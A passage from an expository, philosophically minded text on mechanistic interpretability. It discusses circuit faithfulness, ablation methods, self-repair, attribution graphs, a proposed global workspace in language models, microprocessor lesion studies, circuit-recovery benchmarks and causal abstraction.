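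A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would be judged better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone. Tests on random subsets quickly showed that it was less complete, but the search found gaps about as large for the full circuit as for the small one. The tests give much stronger evidence that these heads take part in the task than that the list explains everything the heads do.

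Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." before the one about the gift. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead, which left "Mary" as the only unrepeated name, did not hurt performance. The researchers admit, however, that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

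It is less clear how far the circuit extends to other models. In the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to either name. In 2023, Jack Merullo and colleagues reported that the circuit reappears in a larger GPT-2 model, and that about 78 per cent of its heads are also used in a different task, naming the colour of an object in a list. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, say that circuit research would be practically doomed if similar networks did not develop similar circuits. That seems too strong, because a circuit found in only one model would still explain that model, though researchers would have to start again with the next.

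### Changing the part, changing the whole

In 2007, Craver proposed a general test, which he called mutual manipulability, of whether something is a component of a mechanism. An investigator should be able to change what the whole does by intervening on the part, and change what the part does by getting the whole to do its task. Neuroscientists test the first condition by damaging or stimulating a brain region, and the second by recording from the region while someone performs a task.

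The name movers meet both conditions. Patching them lowers the logit difference, and they attend strongly to "Mary" when the model processes one of these sentences. The first condition excludes parts that become active without affecting the result, and the second excludes parts that the task needs but that behave the same whether or not the model is performing it.

Mutual manipulability may still include parts that don't belong in the explanation. The bicycle factory's fuse box would pass the test in both directions, since it also carries more current when the line starts. The first layer of neurons in GPT-2 small may pass too, because the task fails without it and its activations change with every word the model reads. To exclude such parts, researchers also need to measure how specific the effect is. If removing a component ruins nearly everything a model does, the component probably supplies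 something general.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can manipulate the behaviour of a whole separately from its parts, because the behaviour consists of what the parts do. In the GPT-2 experiments, changing the sentence changes both the heads' activity and the output. Such an experiment therefore shows that a head takes part in processing these sentences, but it does not show that the whole acts on the head as a separate cause.

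### What an ablation leaves in place

The results of these tests depend on what researchers substitute for the part they remove. Suppose a head outputs 11 for one name and 9 for another. Setting its output to 0 deletes the information about the name, but it also deletes a constant 10 that later layers may rely on. Replacing the output with its average, 10, removes only the information about the name. Wang and colleagues used averages because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results.

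Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Every sentence in the original task repeats a name, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect. They took a separate average for each template to keep the grammar.

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in 2024 that seemingly minor choices of this kind can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They concluded that the score partly reflects the experimenter's method, since the ablation determines what the circuit has to do. A score such as 87 per cent is informative only if the researchers also describe how they removed the rest of the network.

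### Compensation and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent. They repeated the patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now did much of the copying. They selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, and the others had behaved in more varied ways.

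Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had led the model to develop backup components, but that can't be the whole explanation. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and later layers still compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

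The more general name is self-repair. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied it in several families of models in 2024, using ordinary text rather than a single task. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between passages, and sometimes later components overcorrected. Part of it came from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales its residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has a length of 3 in the direction that favours "Mary" over "John" and 4 at right angles to it. Its total length is 5, so the rescaled score is 3/5 = 0.6. Ablating a head that supplied 1 of the 3 reduces the total length to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, and the score to 2/4.47 ≈ 0.45. If the stream were still divided by 5, the score would be 2/5 = 0.4, so rescaling has made up almost a quarter of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that in real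 models it could make up as much as 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

Another part of the repair comes from head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a negative name mover. In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues showed that this head does mainly one thing in all kinds of text. If earlier layers already favour a token that has occurred before, the head lowers that token's score, which keeps the model from copying too confidently. When the name movers are removed, the head has less to suppress. For example, if the name movers add 4 to the score of "Mary" and the head subtracts 1.5 in response, removing the name movers also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 2.5. The researchers attributed about 39 per cent of the self-repair in the indirect object task to this mechanism.

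The evidence that the name movers move names still stands, because it comes from their attention, their weights and their direct effect in the undamaged model. Self-repair shows that a component can contribute a lot even if ablating it causes only a small loss, as the factory's spare paint booth showed.

Compensation adds to the list of functions. The backup heads need a conditional description: they copy the name if the name movers are gone. For head 10.7, "suppresses what the model is already about to copy" is a better account than "negative name mover". Burnston's contextualism allows for functions that depend on conditions, though Farah's warning about damaged brains applies here too.

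### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuits built from features instead of attention heads. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first train a replacement model. It keeps the original model's attention heads but replaces the neurons with millions of features, few of which are active at a time. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each one reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and all later layers. In Anthropic's tests, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

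To study one prompt, they add corrections to the replacement model. They record where the original model's heads attended and keep that fixed, then add an error term to each layer's output:

output of the original neurons = contribution of the features + error

The corrected model now reproduces the original's answer exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error term supplies whatever they miss. With attention fixed, one feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The researchers can therefore draw a graph with arrows from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the possible answers. They delete the arrows and features that matter least and group similar features by hand. The graph also includes error terms, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. If an answer depends heavily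 on these terms, the graph shows that an explanation is missing but not what it would be.

Researchers get evidence for a graph by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a group of features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed that group and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

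They also asked how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path roughly estimates the sum, and another computes its last digit. The second path contains features that act like entries in a table, including one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The two paths then combine. If the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. No step carries a 1 from the units to the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

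When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. Someone who had only its answers and this explanation would have picked the wrong analysis, just as one could not distinguish Cummins's two multiplying machines by their answers alone. The table-like features were also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model had to predict a journal volume's year from its number. This supports the label "adds 6 and 9" better than their activity on sums alone would.

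Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. That figure is based on their own judgement of how much they learned, not a measured rate of correct explanations. They chose their case studies from the successes.

A graph that holds attention fixed doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so the graph would show "Mary" being copied to the output but not why the model copied "Mary" rather than "John". Later in 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic published an extension that also traces how features determine attention.

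### A global workspace?

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic made a claim about how whole models are organised. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that a small set of representations serves the same purpose in a language model as the "global workspace" in a well-known theory of consciousness. According to that theory, specialised processors do most of the brain's work separately, and people become conscious of a piece of information when a shared workspace makes it available to all the processors. Anthropic's post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts deliberately planning to go shopping with adjusting one's posture without noticing.

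Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ would change the stream at the final layer:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

The average runs over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions in the text. Multiplying J by the weights that normally produce the logits gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. At any point in a text, a researcher can list the tokens whose directions are most active. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

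The method selects these directions for their influence on words, so changing them naturally changes the model's output. Experiments on words that the model never outputs are more interesting. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

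The swap might change the answer directly if the direction for "spider" already contains a bit of "8". To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate idea with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate idea took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as expected if the model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs.

They also measured the intermediate ideas without the lens, by averaging activations over many prompts that implied the same idea, and split each result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder:

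| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space activity held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, so its size does not explain its larger effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder acted mostly through the J-space.

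Two further results bear on the word "global". In one experiment, the researchers made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different facts about a country. They did the same with months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. In the second experiment, they gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in the passage's language, but still continued the text in fluent Spanish when asked to.

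Ablating the ten most active directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, also affected tasks unevenly. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice knowledge tests and judgements of sentiment hardly suffered. Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not depending on the J-space. Under that definition, the finding that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be circular. The finding is informative only where researchers can classify the task beforehand, as they could with continuing a passage and naming its language.

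### How well the label fits

Anthropic asked outside experts to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience, called the finding a landmark but listed several differences between the brain and the model. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate and sustain themselves, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. The theory also predicts "ignition", in which information enters the workspace suddenly and either completely or not at all.

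After Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment on this in which they gave the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations shifted smoothly with the proportions. From a little more than a third of the way through the model, the activations switched abruptly from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, although a sharp choice between two readings doesn't by itself show that ideas compete for a limited space.

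In the theory, a global workspace also connects specialised processors that otherwise work separately, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clearly separate modules outside the J-space. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems might be conscious, concluded in their commentary that the case for a global workspace "is not conclusive". The experiments support fairly well a narrower functional description of the J-space as a shared set of representations that many later computations can use. Whether it should also be called a global workspace, like the brain's, depends on features that the experiments did not find or that transformers lack.

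Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, set the analogy aside and was persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. His commentary, also posted as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. In multilingual tasks, the lens showed intermediate words, and swapping them had the expected effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thought could be due to errors in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

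The most instructive failure was on the two-step questions, where swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate idea. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris are related too simply. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly "France" plus "capital city", swapping France for another country partly swaps the answer too, so the experiment can't show that the model reasoned in two steps. He says he replicated the core claims, but his evidence that the model silently uses intermediate steps is clearly weaker than Anthropic's, and that claim matters most for the workspace label.

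Nanda also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. Using the lens is like inspecting half-finished bicycles between stations on the assembly line. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. This reveals the order of the steps, but not how the model adds 4 and 17. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 was meant to answer that kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not yet identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

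Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found one possible exception in Qwen. On ambiguous text, such as a pun or a line that might come from a poem, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", sometimes followed by words such as "song" or "poem". The tokens might mark a procedure for working out what kind of text the model is reading. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the directions for these tokens, the model missed the pun more often. But removing the directions had little effect, and pushing at a single position had none. The researchers call the result preliminary and say that the tokens may only indicate confusion.

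## Telling a correct decomposition from a convenient one

Researchers have no verified explanation of a brain or of GPT-2 to compare their own with, so they may not discover a mistake for years. They can, however, test their methods on a system that people already understand. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined such a test. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and picks out the few whose only problem is the video output. Their damage overlaps on the video card, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how a computer works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a real version of the experiment.

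### The Donkey Kong transistor

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Engineers understand this processor completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts it needs, such as the arithmetic unit or the registers, which hold numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description. They used the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing, as the processor's "behaviours".

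They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

The experiment can show that Donkey Kong needs a transistor, but not that the transistor is there to run Donkey Kong. The transistors belong to parts such as adders, which any program can use. Suppose the chip needs a certain transistor only for one kind of subtraction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does that subtraction before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would stop only that game, but it would also stop a tax program that did the same subtraction. A neuroscientist might still conclude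 that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors, a false discovery that testing a fourth game could refute.

Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity depends on some property of the stimulus. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared the spikes with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, much as cells in the visual system do, but none of the five examples they present is directly related to brightness. The tuning probably arises because the game passes through stages that differ both in what the chip computes and in what is on the screen.

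Analyzing the wiring gave better results. An algorithm that sorted some of the transistors by their connections found several groups, including one that stores values and others that mostly invert signals, although all the transistors are physically alike. This is useful, but far from an explanation of how the chip runs a program. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they wrongly inferred communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

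The chip has clear functional parts, but these methods did not reveal them even with perfect recordings of every transistor. So when neuroscientists use such methods on a brain and find no parts with definite functions, that is weak evidence that the brain has none.

### Was it a fair test?

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, objected that ten seconds of a game with no player is not behaviour. They would first study the shapes on the screen, the scoring and the response to the joystick, as an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would, and only then ask how the chip produces them. Without that analysis, they argued, even a recording of a whole game would not help, because nobody would know which of its many patterns mattered.

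Jonas and Kording had conceded part of this. They wrote that they would have learned more from the lesions if the processor had repeated a single operation, and that knowing about adders would have let them search for one. They added that neuroscientists can rarely, if ever, get a brain to do only one thing. Krakauer and colleagues' advice also seems better suited to finding parts of the game's program than parts of the chip. An analysis of Donkey Kong might list moving the barrels and counting points as functions, but the processor has no separate part for either because it is general-purpose.

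In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster points out that Jonas and Kording never tried stimulation. Someone who could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output would soon learn what it does. They could then learn in the same way what small groups of transistors do as logic gates, and what groups of gates do as adders. This would probably work on the chip if the investigator knew which transistors to group together. Benster admits that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

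Another reply is that disabling parts one at a time is the wrong experiment. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a tiny network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. One of its output neurons, which meant "do nothing", had a connection back to itself that inhibited it. Cutting this loop did more damage than any other single cut. Yet removing the whole neuron, including the loop and its ten other connections, did almost none. Without the loop, one input drove the neuron so hard that the player froze. When that input was also cut, the player moved again.

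To take such combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated each part's Shapley value. This is the difference a part makes when someone adds it to the network, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Suppose a player that moves scores 1 and a frozen one scores 0, and consider only the input and the loop:

| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
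| Loop only | 1 |
| Input only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

If we add the loop before the input, the score stays at 1. If we add the input first, the score drops to 0, and the loop restores it to 1. Averaging the two orders gives the loop a Shapley value of ½ and the input a value of −½. Single cuts would give the loop full credit and show no effect for the input, so they would miss the harm that the loop prevents. The input also had a large negative value in the full network. The method needs many more experiments than single cuts. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that a Shapley value shows how much a part contributes but not what it computes. They learned why the player froze by watching the neurons' activity.

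### Transformers with a known algorithm

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing neuroscience's methods more generally on artificial networks, since researchers can observe and change everything in them. But for most trained networks, researchers don't know the correct decomposition, so they can't check a method's results against it. *Tracr* (2023) describes a way to build transformers whose correct decomposition is known, by compiling a human-written program into their weights. The paper compares interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. It also says that researchers will probably never compile a full language model this way.

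Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from the transformer weights they had been compiled into. The model reproduced more than 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs behaved the same as the originals. It therefore often produced a program that gave the right outputs but differed from the one compiled into the network, though many of the differences were small.

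Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) is a set of test models meant to be more realistic. It contains 85 transformers, each trained so that swapping its activations would have the same effect as the matching swap in a compiled program. Each model therefore has trained weights and a circuit that researchers know in advance.

Researchers can then compare a recovered circuit with the true one by counting the connections it misses or wrongly includes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 of these models. Its method records activations and uses regression to find which components predict which later ones, without intervening on the model. It came about as close to the true circuits as EAP and EAP-IG, two widely used methods that estimate the effects of interventions from gradients,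 and it used much less computation. This suggests that on these tasks the estimated interventions add little to what researchers could learn by observation.

Other comparisons use the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. This standard is less certain because people inferred the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports how many of that circuit's heads each method found, and how well the circuit each method found worked with the rest of the model set to zero. EAP-GP is another gradient method, and ACDC tests connections by removing them one by one and keeps those that matter.

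| Method | Published heads found | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 60% | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 60% | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 67% | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 13% | 0.04 |

The circuit that best matched the published one was far less faithful than EAP's. Another method, CD-T, found none of the published heads. ACDC did badly here, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the opposite ranking on another task. In four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the original accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15 per cent. The results depend so heavily on the task and the test that no single recovery rate would be meaningful for these methods.

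One way to choose a circuit is to run several methods and keep the most faithful result. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this works. They took known circuits from ten InterpBench models and published circuits for four language-model tasks, then made rivals of equal size by replacing some components. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's. They then checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts (for one task, how often it gave a correct answer). A pair of circuits is misranked if the more faithful one does worse on this check.

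With activations from other prompts in place of the missing parts, faithfulness misranked between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent of the pairs of rival circuits, depending on the InterpBench task. With zeros, it misranked up to 70 per cent, which is worse than chance. In one model, using zeros made 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and a rival come out wrong, and the circuit wrongly ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the other. Among circuits that four discovery methods had produced for the language models, faithfulness misranked 13 to 24 per cent of pairs with activations from other prompts.

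Geng and colleagues think this happens because ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements. Restoring some of the normal signals reversed 96 of 100 misrankings they selected, which supports this explanation. Their own standard is also limited, because it compares answers rather than steps, so a circuit could match every answer and still not be the one the model uses.

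### Two formulas for one function

The simplest example of this problem is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. We can write it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)":

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
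| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give 0, 1, 1, 0, so researchers can't tell from the answers which one a network uses. Timing distinguished Cummins's two multipliers, but it doesn't help here because a simple layered network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input. Researchers have to look at the values the network computes between input and output.

Even those values may allow more than one description. Here is a network with two hidden neurons, h and g, that computes exclusive-or:

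h = max(0, A + B)

g = max(0, 2A + 2B − 1)

output = 3h − 2g

| Inputs | h | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To describe a neuron as a logic gate, we choose a cut-off and call any activation above it "true". With a cut-off of 0.5, h is true when A or B is true; with a cut-off of 1.5, only when both are. The same goes for g. Two descriptions are therefore correct for every input. In one, h computes "or", g computes "and", and the output is "h and not g". In the other, h computes "and", g computes "or", and the output is "g and not h".

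We can distinguish the two interpretations by intervening on h. Suppose we set both inputs to 0 but give h the value 1, which it has when A is 1 and B is 0. If h means "or", it is now true while g is false, so the output should be true. If h means "and", it is still false, so the output should be false. The network's output is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3, which is true if we count anything above 0.5 as true. So h can't mean "and". Interpreting h as "or" and g as "and" gives the right prediction for every intervention of this kind.

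The general idea is causal abstraction. An explanation holds if matching interventions on the network and on the explanation give matching results. Let τ be the mapping that translates the network's activations into the explanation's values. Then for every intervention,

τ(state of the network after the intervention) = state of the explanation after the matching intervention

Researchers usually swap in values from other inputs, as we did with h, and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output.

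### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking the answers. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. On average, they could label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

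They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps when their values were swapped. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Causal tests therefore narrowed the choice but didn't settle which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

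The number of explanations grew with network size. In a larger set of networks trained on various logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had only one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

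Some of these explanations differ only in minor ways. A circuit that works with or without some unimportant connection counts as two circuits. Many of the mappings place the same algorithm in different neurons, which matters for editing the network but less for understanding how it solves the problem. The hardest result to dismiss is that two different algorithms both passed the causal test in one network.

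It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models, where nobody can list all the circuits. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They suggest that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. The comparison seems less apt for explaining how a particular network works, because researchers can inspect the network's internals and intervene on them.

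### When the mapping does the computing

Causal abstraction also depends on what kind of mapping researchers allow. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2A + B, where the inputs A and B are each 0 or 1. The activation has a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each pair of inputs, so it only records what the inputs were. If we can group these values in any way we like, we can call 1 and 2 "true" and 0 and 3 "false", and claim that the neuron represents exclusive-or. But the exclusive-or comes from our grouping, and no single cut-off on the activation would produce it.

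In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm that solves the same task, provided the mapping is unrestricted. They assumed, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that the activations at each layer can lead to every possible output. The first assumption means that the input can be recovered from the activations, so the mapping can assign them the value that the algorithm would have at that point. The second ensures that, for any intervention on the algorithm, some set of activations will produce the required answer. They also trained powerful nonlinear mappings on language models with random weights. These models could not do the indirect object task, but the mappings still reached an interchange intervention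 accuracy of 100 per cent.

The proof shows that a perfect score means little unless the mapping is restricted, not that explanations from causal abstraction are false. Most researchers already restrict it to linear mappings, in which a value corresponds to a direction or a flat subspace of the activations. This excludes the trick with 2A + B. The justification is that networks seem to represent many features as directions, but linear mappings will miss any value that a network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues saw this as a dilemma, because they knew of no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity once the linear restriction is lifted.

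Another restriction is to require the mapping to work on inputs it was not trained on. A mapping that has only memorised which activation goes with which value should fail on them. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued along these lines in 2025 that questions about which computation a system implements are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. But a flexible mapping may learn the algorithm itself from its training examples, and it would then generalise well even if the network never computed the algorithm's steps.

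### Choosing among explanations that pass

The result with random weights suggests running the whole procedure on an untrained network as a control, as Lepori and colleagues did when they looked for modules. Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on something the network learned, and several rival explanations could pass.

Statistical tests can provide a different baseline. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on them, and whether they contain unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a network came close to meeting all three criteria, while those found in trained language models met them to varying degrees. Such tests can identify a poor circuit, but two good circuits may both pass.

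To choose between explanations that pass, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, would prefer the shortest. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which Braun and colleagues also used to choose the parts of a network:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The first term measures complexity and the second measures unfaithfulness, since a less accurate explanation needs more correcting. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it, instead of adding the two terms. They apply the limit to each part separately, so someone with only a part's description must be able to reproduce what the part does to within that error. This rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function" and explanations that get the final output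 right but the steps wrong.

This seems a promising answer to unrestricted mappings, as long as the length of the mapping counts too. A table that assigns a value to every combination of 20 binary inputs needs 1,048,576 entries, whereas a formula might need a few dozen symbols. It is less convincing for choosing between short explanations. "(A or B) and not (A and B)" uses four logical operations and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" uses five, but that is little reason to think a network uses the first. Both compute exclusive-or, which takes one operation in a language that has a symbol for it. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation, and they report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on who is reading the explanation, and propose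 optimising a measure of the model's own structure instead.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations, and that this gives all these tests something to aim at. (Ayonrinde is also one of Gauderis's co-authors.) They want explanations that are about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer, so reproducing only the outputs isn't enough.

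They also hold that the explanation inside a network is unique, which appears to contradict Méloux and colleagues. The small network with h and g suggests how both could be right. Its full arithmetic is unique and can be read off the weights, but the description "h computes 'or'" leaves out the difference between an activation of 1 and one of 2. An explanation of a large model has to leave out much more to be short enough to understand, and researchers who leave out different things can explain the same arithmetic differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that their field also depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. If the conjecture is false for some network, its unique explanation exists, but people can't use it to understand the network.

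## What explanation by parts allows people to predict and change

Most people who want an explanation of a language model want to use it to predict what the model will do or to change the model, but neither requires an explanation. A clerk who has recorded the bicycle factory's output for years can predict next week's output without knowing how anyone builds a wheel. A manager who wants blue bicycles instead of red ones can put a second paint booth at the factory gate without knowing where the first one is. An explanation also may not give people control, since astronomers can explain an eclipse but can't prevent it. Cummins's example of the falling leaf shows that an explanation doesn't always allow prediction either. An account of a model's parts therefore needs separate tests for prediction and control.

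### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
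2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved output of the neurons in a few neighbouring layers at one token.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability comes back.

If the probability rises to 0.462, those layers have restored half of the probability that the noise removed, which suggests that they carry much of the fact.

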